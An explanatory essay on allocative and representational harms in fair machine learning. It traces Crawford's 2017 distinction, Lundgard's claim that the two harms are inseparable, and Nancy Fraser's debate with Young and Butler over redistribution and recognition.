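# Allocative and Representational Harms in Machine Learning: How They Interact

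## What are allocative and representational harms, and why were they distinguished?

Fair machine learning (fair ML) is the field that defines, measures and tries to reduce unfairness in machine learning systems. Since 2017, many fair ML researchers have sorted the harms these systems do to social groups into two types. An *allocative harm* (or "allocational harm" in some papers) occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or housing, from members of a group. A *representational harm* occurs when a system lowers a group's standing by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it, or by wrongly defining its identity, whether or not any resource is at stake. Both often occur in the same system, and much of the disagreement in the field is about how they interact.

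### From data to decisions and depictions

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from examples, rather than one that a person writes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe how such models are usually built. Developers choose a population, then record facts about each case (the features) and the answer they want the model to learn (the label). A lender's features might be income and past debts, and its label whether the borrower repaid. Training searches for the function from features to labels that makes the fewest or least serious mistakes on the recorded cases. Developers test the result on cases they held back, then apply it to people outside the data. The output is often a probability, so somebody also has to choose the cut-off above which the lender approves a loan.

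A model learns whatever its labels record, and labels are often proxies. An arrest may stand in for a crime, or a manager's rating for a candidate's ability. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that underrates women, but it doesn't help because people had rated the women unfairly, and the new data have the same bias.

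Some machine learning outputs are used to make decisions about people. For example, a score can determine who gets a mortgage or who waits for trial in jail. Other outputs are depictions of people, such as the pictures a search engine returns for "doctor", the tags a photo program attaches to a face, or the paragraph a language model writes about an immigrant.

### The two definitions

The standard definitions come from Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who presented them in a 2017 conference talk. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]*, Crawford said that an allocative harm happens when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", and gave the example of a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. She said a representational harm happens when a system helps to keep some groups subordinate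 "along the lines of identity". The best-known case is Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The label repeated an old slander that Black people are not fully human, though it didn't deny anyone a loan or a job.

Allocative and representational harms differ in whom they affect. The victims of the mortgage software could in principle be listed: they are the women who applied and should have been approved. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that the victims of a representational harm can't be listed this way. The harm changes what people believe about a group, and therefore the group's place in society, so it affects every member, including those who never used the system.

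A single output can cause either kind of harm, or both. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements hinting at an arrest record more often than searches for names common among white Americans. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a lender sees the advertisements and turns Black applicants away, the harm is allocative. Even if no lender sees them, the advertisements spread a stereotype, which is a representational harm. The two terms therefore classify effects, and calling a whole system "allocative" or "representational" is shorthand for its main effects.

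### The kinds of representational harm

According to notes on Packt Hub, a site for software developers, Crawford's talk listed five kinds of representational harm: stereotyping, failures of recognition, denigration, under-representation and "ex-nomination", a term from cultural theory for the way a dominant group goes unnamed because it is treated as the norm. The list in common use today is slightly different. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic harms and adopted names that Katzman's group had drawn up for image tagging, the task of labelling pictures with descriptive words.

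- **Stereotyping** ties a group to an over-general belief about it. Katzman and colleagues cite taggers that label female doctors as nurses and female snowboarders as men. Correct tags can stereotype too, if a system describes men by their professions and women by their looks.
- **Demeaning** casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. The gorilla label and the arrest advertisements both belong here. So do the filters Shelby and colleagues describe that are more likely to score a sentence as toxic because it mentions a disability or a gay identity.
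- **Erasing** leaves a group out, or leaves out the things bound up with its identity. One woman told researchers that she had searched for lesbian weddings and kept seeing straight ones.
- **Reifying** treats a social category as natural and fixed. Software that sorts faces into "male" and "female" presupposes that gender shows in the face and that there are two genders.

Shelby and colleagues add two types of representational harm. One is alienating people by ignoring that their group membership matters to what a picture shows, and the other is denying people the chance to say who they are. The types of representational harm overlap, which is part of why they are awkward to measure. For example, a program that tags a non-binary person as a man treats gender as if it had only two categories, takes the choice of label away from that person, and arguably erases non-binary people as a group.

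### Quality-of-service harm

A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another. Speech recognition is the usual example. Shelby and colleagues report a study that found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black users described changing how they talked to get a usable answer. The cause may simply be too little training data from that group. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset widely used to train image recognition, came from the United States, and 2.1% came from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a model trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India and Pakistan than in Western ones.

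Researchers have not settled how to classify the harm done when a product works worse for some people than for others. It can be called allocative because a working product is itself a benefit, and some people get less of it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) includes "services" in its definition of allocational harm, but it also has a third category, "capability fairness", for gaps in performance. According to Packt Hub, Crawford's talk treated much the same failures as representational. It classed cameras that took Asian faces to be blinking, and software that could not process darker skin, as failures of recognition because they affect dignity as well as convenience. Bad service can also lead to a clearly allocative harm, for instance when software garbles an applicant's words in a video interview. It is safest to treat bad service as a separate type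 of harm that can turn into either of the others.

The taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues has two types of harm besides these three: interpersonal harms, such as stalking or loss of privacy, and societal harms, such as misinformation or environmental damage. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed. This figure measures how often researchers write about several types together, so it doesn't establish that the harms cause one another.

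### What the distinction was for

Crawford worked out the distinction in 2017 with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. In a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2018), she said that the four had reviewed the computer science papers on bias and found that they covered only economic harm. Researchers judged a system biased if it deprived someone of a job, bail or credit, but not if it only denigrated a community.

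Crawford brought this distinction to a much larger audience in December 2017 with "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference. Nearly 8,000 researchers attended the conference in Long Beach, California, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. In Packt Hub's notes on the talk, allocative harms are immediate and occur in discrete transactions that can be counted, such as a bank approving or rejecting an application. Representational harms affect attitudes and beliefs over the long term, and their effects are diffuse and hard to formalise or track.

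The mathematics of the period bears the contrast out. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, and the early ones all start from a decision. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model says yes, and A for the applicant's group. Demographic parity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

that is, the same rate of approval in both groups. If a bank approves 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, it misses parity by 20 percentage points. Equality of opportunity asks for equal rates only among applicants who deserve a yes, for instance those who would in fact repay. Suresh and Guttag observe that because such definitions concern classification and decision-making, they address allocative harms.

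Similar figures can be computed for depictions, but it is much less clear what they should be. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Should an image search for "CEO" show 5% women, or half, or something between? Results that match the real share repeat whatever injustice shaped it, but showing a different share requires someone to choose a target. That choice is partly about values, so better statistics will not settle it. Suresh and Guttag leave the matter to the people affected, while Google changed its results to show more women. Crawford asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" when she raised the same difficulty about removing offensive associations from data.

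There are two explanations for why the field first focused on allocative harms. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues suggest in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) that researchers neglected representation because it is hard to formalise. Katzman and colleagues attribute the focus to the subject matter of the founding work, which dealt with employment, finance and housing, where systems allocate resources and opportunities. Image and language software mostly did not. Both explanations are plausible, but the second better explains why the category of representational harm caught on as image and language systems spread.

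The distinction corrected the imbalance more in some areas of research than in others. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, links 198 of them to allocative harm and 104 to representational harm, though many are counted in more than one category. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) still calls research on representational fairness "a relative backwater" and notes that its measures tend to borrow the logic of demographic parity. Tests of language models, however, give more attention to representational harm. Rauh and colleagues reviewed 17 of these tests in 2022 and found none that directly measured an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. So researchers study allocation in software that scores people and representation in software that writes or draws. Few studies measure both harms together, as researchers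 would need to do to learn how they interact.

### Representation as the root of allocation

The 2017 talk added a second category, representational harm, to the allocative harms the field had been studying, and it also made a claim about their cause. Dobbe and colleagues report Crawford as arguing that the biases behind representational harm lie "at the root of all forms of allocative harm", and the notes from Packt Hub record the same point in nearly the same words.

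The claim covers two routes from representation to allocation, which later writers tend not to distinguish. In the first, software produces the representation and a person acts on it. Crawford's example, as Gizmodo tells it, was the advertisements Sweeney studied. An employer looks up an applicant's name, sees a hint of a criminal record and hires someone else. In the second, the model itself acts on the representation. Shelby and colleagues write that beliefs about social groups enter a model's inputs and outputs, and that "these representations shape model decisions and their distribution of resources". A model that has absorbed a stereotype may also rank job applicants, so the stereotype can affect who is hired without any employer seeing it. Evidence that employers act on what they see doesn't show that a stereotype in a model's data changes its rankings, or vice versa.

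Later work has kept the one-way picture, in which representational harms lead to allocational ones. Rauh and colleagues cautiously describe representational harms as "often upstream" of allocational ones, but damaging in their own right. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim in their May 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, where they call allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias". The works they cite for that sentence are about the psychology of human prejudice, so the evidence applies more to employers than to models. Elsewhere in the review, they write more cautiously that models can create unequal access to jobs or credit "in part" because of representational biases in their training data, and that quality-of-service harms can contribute to both other types.

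The milder version is easier to defend. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a widely used software toolkit, notes that a system can behave unfairly because it has too few data points about some group, with no social prejudice involved. A medical model that pools men and women, although a disease progresses differently in each, may steer treatment away from women who need it without encoding any low opinion of women. Missing data could be called a form of under-representation, which Crawford did count as a representational harm. But defending the word "all" this way stretches "representational" to cover most of what can go wrong with a data set.

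A second doubt is whether the influence runs only from representation to allocation. Suresh and Guttag describe model development as a cycle, because decisions influenced by models change the world from which developers draw their next round of data. Dobbe and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, the patrols make more arrests there, and the new records make those places look more dangerous, whatever the true crime rate. The way a city allocates patrols therefore affects how the residents of those places are depicted. Alan Lundgard goes further and argues that the two harms cannot be separated. If he is right, an account that runs only from representation to allocation leaves out half of the process, and the question becomes whether withholding jobs, loans or safety from a group also shapes how later systems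 depict it.

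## What does it mean to say that the two harms cannot be separated?

The claim that allocative and representational harms are inseparable comes from Lundgard's (2020) *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, which borrows a distinction from philosophy. Any principle for distributing things has a measure, which is what it distributes, and a rule, which is how it distributes it. In "equal accuracy for every group", the measure is accuracy and the rule is equality. Lundgard worries that researchers who conflate the two will take one for granted, usually the measure. In both of his cases, the rule favors a disadvantaged group, but its members may still lose out because the system distributes the wrong thing.

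### A hiring test that some applicants cannot use

Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed search résumés for promising candidates and send them timed skills tests. Lundgard supposes, charitably, that a platform distributes its tests fairly and even sends extra ones to groups that employers have tended to exclude, such as disabled people. In 2018, 19% of disabled adults in the United States had a job, compared with 66% of other adults. But the test may not work with a screen reader, the software that turns a web page into speech or braille for blind users. A blind candidate then cannot finish a test that an equally skilled sighted candidate can. Even if the screen reader works, moving around a page with it can take longer, which is a disadvantage on a timed test. Sending blind candidates more of these tests will therefore not get them more jobs.

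An audit that counted tests would find nothing wrong. The candidate may never learn why she failed, so she has no reason to ask for another format, whereas she could at least argue with a human recruiter. The case is hypothetical but realistic. Lundgard notes that developers typically don't build such tests to work with screen readers, but he doesn't study any real applicants taking one.

By the definitions used so far, the blind candidate suffers an allocative harm because she loses a chance at a job. Lundgard instead calls unfairness allocative if redistributing resources can fix it, and representational if it can't. More tests can't fix this unfairness, so it counts as representational on his definition. He therefore finds the two harms closely connected partly because he classifies them by remedy rather than effect. But a test that only sighted people can take also causes a representational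 harm in the usual sense, because it implies that job applicants are all sighted.

### Auto-complete for African-American English

Lundgard's other case is software that suggests the next word as someone types. It tends to predict standard American English better than African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) tries to correct this kind of gap. It takes its rule from the philosopher John Rawls, whose "difference principle" permits inequalities only if they most benefit the people who are worst off, and it treats accuracy as the resource to be distributed.

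Developers usually train a model to make its average loss as small as possible, where loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. If group *k* makes up a share α<sub>k</sub> of users and has an average loss of R<sub>k</sub>, training minimises

α<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + …

and a small group hardly affects the total. Suppose that 90% of users write standard English and have a loss of 1, while 10% write AAE and have a loss of 3. The average is 1.2. A change that lowers the majority's loss to 0.9 and raises the minority's to 3.5 brings the average down to 1.16, so ordinary training accepts it. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to minimise

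max(R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, …),

which is the loss of whichever group fares worst. This goal rules the change out, because 3.5 is more than 3.

Companies often don't know which users belong to which group, so the researchers needed a method that works without that information. Their method counts only predictions whose loss is above a threshold η and penalizes each one by (loss − η)². Training then concentrates on the people the model serves badly, whatever their group. The researchers proved that this limits the worst-off group's loss if no group is smaller than a known size.

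Predictions can also get worse over time for users who are already served badly, because some of them give up and the next model learns from less of their writing. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, chance differences drove almost everyone in one group away within 500 rounds. The new method kept accuracy steady at about 80%.

For the auto-complete test, the researchers trained models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in AAE from 10% to 90%. They recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets, all in AAE or all in standard English, with a model's help, and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate users staying and leaving. With the new method, median satisfaction among the simulated AAE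 users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who stayed rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for simulated users of standard English.

Lundgard doubts that the higher accuracy necessarily benefits AAE speakers. It could help, since messaging apps often flag AAE words as misspelled. But some speakers use AAE partly to defy the dominant way of writing and to show solidarity with one another. When a phone company's software finishes their sentences in AAE, they may feel that it is appropriating their language or stereotyping them. Lundgard says he doesn't know which reaction is more common. The workers had typed as if they were AAE speakers, and the researchers had not collected their demographic details, so nobody had asked people who identified themselves as AAE speakers.

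*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about several uses of language models, including auto-complete for emails and text messages. Respondents mostly wanted either standard English or a switch that let them choose between it and African American English (AAE). They favoured standard English for email and were more willing to let software match their dialect in text messages. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) had 498 AAE speakers answer hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from a simulated assistant that used AAE in one round and standard English in the other. Participants who noticed the difference relied slightly more on the standard English version, trusted it more and preferred it. One participant said the AAE version "sounds like a joke and not natural", though another said its answers "felt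 more like me talking".

These results only partly support Lundgard's worry. The assistant in the experiment spoke AAE to people, whereas auto-complete predicts what they were about to write. An accurate keyboard would suggest AAE to someone writing AAE, and standard English to the same person writing to her bank. The survey respondents wanted control over the dialect, and a keyboard takes that away if it guesses the dialect from who the user is. The problem is more that the guess is based on identity than that the keyboard is accurate. Greater accuracy is also easier to support when software only has to understand speech. According to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech recognition research, AAE speakers still face higher error rates. Even so, the benefit of accuracy depends on how the software is used. Lundgard's own comparison is face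 recognition, where better accuracy on Black faces may not benefit Black people if the police use it to watch them.

### Four claims in one phrase

Lundgard concludes that the two harms are "not mutually exclusive, but mutually reinforcing". He concedes that it is difficult to specify the relationship between them, and his phrase leaves room for at least four claims:

- Each harm causes the other.
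- One act can be both harms at once.
- A remedy for one harm fails if it neglects the other.
- The distinction between the harms is unsound.

The two cases give little evidence that the harms are "mutually reinforcing" in the most natural sense, that each causes the other. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), a paper on research methods for language software, describes the more familiar direction, in which representational harm leads to worse performance for some groups, which then leads to allocative harm. The hiring test fits this pattern, since a mistaken picture of who applies for jobs keeps blind people from getting them. In the other direction, Lundgard writes that misallocating a resource can "reproduce and entrench" representational harms. One can imagine this happening if blind applicants fail the test and never join the firm, because an algorithm that looks for people like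 the firm's best employees would then have no blind employees to learn from. But Lundgard doesn't trace this effect in any actual case.

The simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues shows how poor service to a group and its shrinking share of the training data could reinforce each other. This is a different kind of feedback loop, because a group can be scarce in a data set without anyone thinking less of it. The simulation doesn't show that either poor service or scarce data lowers a group's standing.

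The case for saying that one act can be both harms at once is much stronger, and the clearest example comes from outside machine learning. American law requires employers and public places to make "reasonable accommodation" for disabled people, such as ramps, sign-language interpreters or flexible hours. If a restaurant's only entrance has steps, a wheelchair user can't get in to eat, and the steps also mark her as someone the owners did not expect as a customer. Building a ramp redistributes resources, because it costs money, and is also a form of recognition, because it lets her take part in public life like anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised May 2026), the law generally treats a failure to accommodate as discrimination rather than as a failure to compensate people for a deficiency. But the law does not require changes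 that would impose an "undue" burden, so applying it still requires deciding how much is reasonable to spend.

The encyclopedia complicates this with a case in which the restaurant saves money by letting wheelchair users in through the service entrance. They can now have the same meal as everyone else, but they may fairly object that the restaurant treats them as second-class customers. The steps caused both harms, but the cheaper fix removes only the allocative harm and leaves the representational one in place.

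A hiring test that blind applicants can't use keeps them from competing for a job and treats them as people who were never going to apply. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) offer a way to describe such double harms. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and one effect may be that somebody passes the salt. They apply this to text generators by separating what an output does from its effects in the world, and they treat harms of every type as effects. Their list of acts that erase a group includes excluding its members and refusing to accommodate them. Both can also deny people something they need, so a single act can have two distinct harmful effects.

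Lundgard's cases also lend some support to the claim about remedies. Extra tests don't help people who can't take them, and extra accuracy may come across as an insult. But the hiring test could be fixed by making it work with a screen reader, and a firm could do that purely because its lawyers insisted, without anyone there changing their view of blind people. A defender of resource measures could say that the platform counted the wrong resource and should have counted usable tests. Lundgard anticipates this reply and answers that any resource will raise the same problem, because people differ in what they can do with it. He would rather measure what people are able to do. Whoever is right, the hiring case shows that an allocation can fail if it ignores differences between people, which is weaker than the claim that it must fail unless their standing changes.

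Disability benefits are a stronger example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that paying people on the basis of a medical label can reinforce the stereotype that disabled people are helpless and pitiable, so a remedy for allocative harm may worsen representational harm. A remedy for representational harm can also neglect resources. Neither of Lundgard's cases covers this failure, but a job platform could, for example, fill its home page with respectful photographs of blind professionals and leave the test unchanged.

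Neither case shows that the distinction itself is unsound. Lundgard says that the line between the harms seems "very narrow" when a system allocates accuracy, and he is right that such cases are hard to classify, as quality-of-service harms have been since the distinction was new. But a few hard cases don't show that there is no distinction, and nobody could say that two harms reinforce each other without being able to tell them apart. Lundgard quotes the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who rejects the idea that redistribution and recognition are "mutually exclusive alternatives". One can agree with her that justice needs both and still think that they are different.

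### The case for keeping the types apart

The main reason to distinguish the two harms is that a representational harm may never deprive anyone of a resource. As Suresh and Guttag observed, the search advertisements that hint at arrest records do harm even if no lender refuses a loan. Anyone who took "inseparable" to mean that every representational harm eventually leads to a lost job or loan would overlook this harm or keep waiting for proof that it mattered.

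Some researchers have come close to this mistake. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 16% gave as motives both an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocative one. For papers on stereotypes, the distant harm was usually that stereotypes might influence software that filters résumés. Many of these papers used the imagined effect to justify the research without measuring it. Across the review, 30 papers gave allocative harms as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

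If a stereotype matters only because it might keep someone from getting a job, then a study that found no effect on hiring would mean the stereotype was harmless. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right", because language helps to keep some groups below others. People who look down on a dialect readily come to look down on its speakers, and Americans have long justified racial hierarchy partly by describing the speech of non-white people as deficient.

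People value being treated as equals for its own sake, and it is part of what they want jobs and money for. The wheelchair user at the service entrance has a complaint whatever her income is. Sceptics who think low standing matters only because of its effects on people's work, safety or treatment do have a point about evidence. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy at the moment the system produces it, while people's beliefs may change then or later. On that view, a researcher could report a harm without checking whether the output had changed what anyone thought or felt. Researchers can reasonably count representational harms as harms in themselves and still ask for evidence that they have occurred.

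Another objection is practical. If researchers treat the harms as separate, they may study them separately, and nobody will look at a system's overall effect on people. The auto-complete study illustrates the danger, because it improved the measure it had chosen but did not ask AAE speakers whether they liked the result. It did warn against using its method for loans or university admissions, since the people the method finds to be worst off may not match the groups with a history of discrimination. But the study missed speakers' opinions because it measured only one thing, and using a single name for both harms would not have changed that. A team that had both types in mind could have tested the keyboard's accuracy and also asked speakers whether its suggestions were insulting.

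So the two harms can be distinct in concept but inseparable in practice. They are distinct because each can occur without the other. The search advertisements need not keep anyone from getting a loan, and the medical model that pools men and women need not demean anyone. The harms are inseparable when one decision causes both. A firm that builds its only hiring test for sighted people prevents blind applicants from competing and shows that it doesn't expect them to. How closely the harms are linked depends on the system and on the repairs available. At the restaurant, a ramp at the front door would remove both harms, while the service entrance removes only the allocative one.

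## What did the dispute over redistribution and recognition establish?

Fraser's view that justice needs both redistribution and recognition comes from a dispute among political theorists in the 1990s, two decades before Crawford's talk. For about 150 years, arguments about social justice had mostly concerned who gets what. By the 1990s, many feminist, anti-racist and gay movements were also demanding recognition, meaning equal social standing for people whom the dominant culture ignored or looked down on. Some on the left thought these demands distracted from economic inequality. Others replied that economic remedies had done too little for women and minorities. The underlying theoretical question was whether maldistribution (an unjust division of resources) and misrecognition (the denial of equal standing) are one injustice or two.

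### Two attempts at reduction

One way to unite redistribution and recognition is to treat everything that matters to justice as a good that society shares out. On this view, as *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* describes it, dignity and status are goods like income, and injustice means that somebody has too little of them. Rawls partly adopted this view when he counted the social bases of self-respect among the "primary goods" that a just society distributes fairly. The view is attractive because it lets us assess every injustice in the same way, by comparing how much of each good people have.

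Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, objected in 1990 that respect is a relation between people and not a divisible good. A city can give every resident a bus pass, but it can't hand out respect in the same way and can only change how its officials treat people. This is a good objection to treating respect as a possession, but someone could still compare how often officials are rude to different groups.

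The German philosopher Axel Honneth argued, conversely, that maldistribution is a form of misrecognition. He held that people depend on the approval of others for a sound sense of themselves, and that a society's division of income reflects its judgements about whose contributions deserve recognition. On this view, if care work pays badly, it is because society has little respect for it.

In her Stanford lectures, *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, Fraser (1996) tested each reduction with a case. The first is a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to pick him up. He has money and a good job, so his share of resources doesn't explain the refusals. The drivers refuse him because he is Black, and a higher salary would not make them stop. A distributive theorist might answer that a taxi ride is a resource too, and in the vocabulary of fair ML the banker does suffer an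 allocative harm. The case therefore shows that a fair share of money and legal rights doesn't prevent misrecognition, but it doesn't show that misrecognition can occur without the loss of any resource.

Fraser's other case is a skilled white factory worker who loses his job because a speculative merger closes the plant. The owners are pursuing profit. Nobody has to think less of him or his trade for this to happen, and greater public esteem for industrial workers would not reopen the plant. A defender of Honneth could reply that the law lets owners close plants without the workers' consent, which reflects how little standing workers have. Their low standing may explain why he had so little protection, but it doesn't explain why this plant closed while another stayed open.

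The layoff is a weaker objection to a purely moral version of Honneth's view, on which economic inequality, whatever its cause, is wrong because it marks some people as less than full members of society. But that version faces a different objection, which is that hunger is bad for the hungry regardless of what it signals about their standing.

Fraser saw that either side could still define the other's kind of injustice as a form of its own. If respect counts as a good to be distributed, every insult is a distributive wrong, and if every pay scale expresses a judgement of worth, every unjust wage is an insult. She called both moves tautologies and warned that they make it harder to notice when a remedy for one injustice worsens the other. Her cases support the conclusion that remedying one injustice can't be relied on to remedy the other, but she did not claim to have proved that neither kind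 can be reduced to the other.

### Participatory parity

Fraser instead proposes a single standard, participatory parity, which requires social arrangements that let all adults interact as peers. Equal legal rights are necessary for this but not enough, and parity has two further conditions. The *objective* condition is that people have the resources to be independent and to have a "voice", which rules out deprivation, exploitation and gross disparities in wealth, income or leisure. The *intersubjective* condition is that a society's institutionalised values express equal respect for everyone and give everyone a fair chance to earn esteem. The laid-off worker lacks the first and the banker lacks the second. Fraser leaves open how much economic inequality is compatible with parity, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure parity.

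She also uses parity to decide which complaints are justified, because low standing is not always unjust. Scientists may give creationist beliefs no weight when they decide which research to fund, since those beliefs conflict with the purpose of science. But a hospital that turned creationists away would treat them unjustly.

In *Rethinking Recognition* (Fraser, 2000), misrecognition occurs when institutions apply values that make some people less than full partners in social life. Fraser's examples include marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples and police profiling that associates some racial groups with crime. Being disliked, or even depicted badly, is not enough to count as misrecognition. Unlike Honneth, Fraser doesn't define misrecognition by its effect on the victim's mind, because every claim for recognition would then depend on a psychological theory that might be false. She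 also doesn't define it as prejudice, because the cure would then be to police people's beliefs.

Fraser imagines a spectrum of groups, from those whose injustice is mainly economic to those whose injustice is mainly cultural. The working class, as orthodox Marxists see it, is at the economic end, and gay and lesbian people are at the cultural end. In the middle are "bivalent" groups, which suffer both injustices, neither as a mere by-product of the other. Women, for example, do most unpaid care work and are concentrated in lower-paid jobs, and they also face harassment, assault and demeaning depictions. Changing the division of labour would not by itself end the harassment, nor would more respectful depictions by themselves raise wages.

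The two ends of the spectrum are simplifications. Fraser concludes that virtually every oppressed group is bivalent to some degree, meaning that it suffers both economic and status injury. For example, gay people who come out may put their jobs at risk, which makes it harder for them to campaign for respect. She adds that the proportions of the two injuries "must be determined empirically in every case".

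*From Redistribution to Recognition?* (Fraser, 1997), an essay first published in 1995, also describes how the injustices reinforce each other. Biased cultural norms become part of how the state and the economy work, while economic disadvantage keeps people from taking an equal part in making the culture. People with little money or free time, for example, have less say in how their society portrays them. The result is often a "vicious circle". Fraser thus gives a reason to expect influence in both directions, which Lundgard's phrase "mutually reinforcing" lacked, but she doesn't measure how strong either influence is.

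Fraser treats distribution and recognition as two ways of analysing the same practice, a position she calls "perspectival dualism". She rejects "substantive dualism", which assigns redistribution to the economy and recognition to culture, because markets are full of judgements about whose work is worth what, and much of culture is made for sale. A welfare office pays out money and also classifies the people it pays. Hiding one's sexuality has material costs, though it looks like a cultural matter. The restaurant that sends wheelchair users through the service entrance does well on distribution but badly on recognition.

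### How aid can stigmatise

Fraser distinguishes *affirmative* remedies, which correct unjust outcomes without changing the process that produces them, from *transformative* remedies, which change that process. Both kinds exist for injustices of distribution and of recognition, and her examples are whole political programmes.

| | Affirmative | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Redistribution** | The liberal welfare state moves income to existing groups, but can stigmatise them | Socialism reorganises production, which blurs the lines between groups and can reduce some misrecognition |
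| **Recognition** | Mainstream multiculturalism raises respect for existing identities | Deconstruction unsettles the categories themselves, such as gay and straight |

Fraser's main example of a remedy that backfires is Aid to Families with Dependent Children, an American programme that paid cash to poor families, many of them headed by single mothers. Only the poor qualified, so claiming the money identified a family as poor. The payments did not change the conditions that made these families poor, so the state had to keep paying. Recipients came to seem permanently in need, and eventually privileged at taxpayers' expense. She writes that such programmes often add "the insult of misrecognition to the injury of deprivation".

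The payment alone doesn't produce the stigma. American social insurance also pays benefits, but it was designed for men in steady jobs, and the public thinks its recipients earned them. Single mothers seemed to be getting something for nothing because the public did not count raising children as work. Fraser concludes that welfare reform can't succeed unless people also come to value care more.

Remedies for misrecognition can have economic costs. Laws meant to protect women by limiting their employment kept some of them out of better-paid jobs. In a later dispute over unpaid pregnancy leave, some feminists wanted a special policy and warned that without it women would risk losing their jobs. Others wanted to include pregnancy in general disability leave and warned that special leave would discourage employers from hiring women of childbearing age. Fraser thought both groups were right. She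 preferred policies such as "comparable worth", which raises pay in jobs done mostly by women to match equally valuable jobs done mostly by men, because it addresses low pay and low esteem together.

Fraser's general preference for transformative remedies is less well supported. The hostility to one American programme illustrates how targeted aid can create stigma, but it doesn't show that most targeted aid does so, or that socialism would avoid it. Fraser concedes that her preferred combination of socialism and deconstruction is remote from how most women and people of colour currently see their interests and identities. Poor families also need money before the economy can be reorganised. The case for checking how a remedy affects both resources and standing doesn't depend on accepting socialism or deconstruction.

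### Did Fraser divide what is one?

Fraser's 1995 essay described a dilemma for women and racial minorities, who need both redistribution and recognition even though the two remedies seem to conflict. Redistribution often aims to abolish the differences between groups, for instance by ending the division between men's and women's work, while recognition often aims to affirm those differences.

In *Unruly Categories*, Young argued that Fraser had created this dilemma by opposing culture to political economy. She agreed that some writers on multiculturalism neglected economic inequality, but called Fraser's solution "worse than the disease". In her view, most movements seek recognition as a means to economic and political justice. Many activists who promote African-American identity, for example, hope that solidarity will bring services and jobs to Black neighbourhoods. Young wanted more categories,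 fitted to particular groups and issues, instead of two opposed ones.

In *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, Fraser replied that she had diagnosed the split, not invented it. She cited a march of Black men on Washington at which, she said, nobody raised a socio-economic demand. Fraser and Young both had examples, but neither counted how many movements fitted her description. Young was at least partly right about the dilemma, because Fraser dropped the term "dilemma" as misleading in the published version of her Stanford lectures and described various smaller tensions instead. But if recognition is chiefly a means to economic and political justice, it is hard to explain what the banker is missing, since he already has an income and a vote.

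The philosopher Judith Butler made a more radical criticism in *Merely Cultural*, which began as a 1996 lecture. Butler objects to Fraser's placing gay and lesbian struggles at the cultural end of the spectrum. The argument starts from Friedrich Engels, who held that production includes producing human beings as well as food, clothing and shelter. Socialist feminists of the 1970s and 1980s built on this to argue that the family is part of the economy, because it produces the next generation of workers. Rules about sexuality maintain a particular kind of family, so on this argument they belong to the economy too.

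Butler also notes that tax and property law at the time treated the family as an economic unit and excluded same-sex couples from it. Gay people could be denied a dead partner's property, or the right to make medical decisions for a dying one. Butler asks whether anyone can separate misrecognition from material oppression "even analytically" if a cultural norm about families also determines who gets property.

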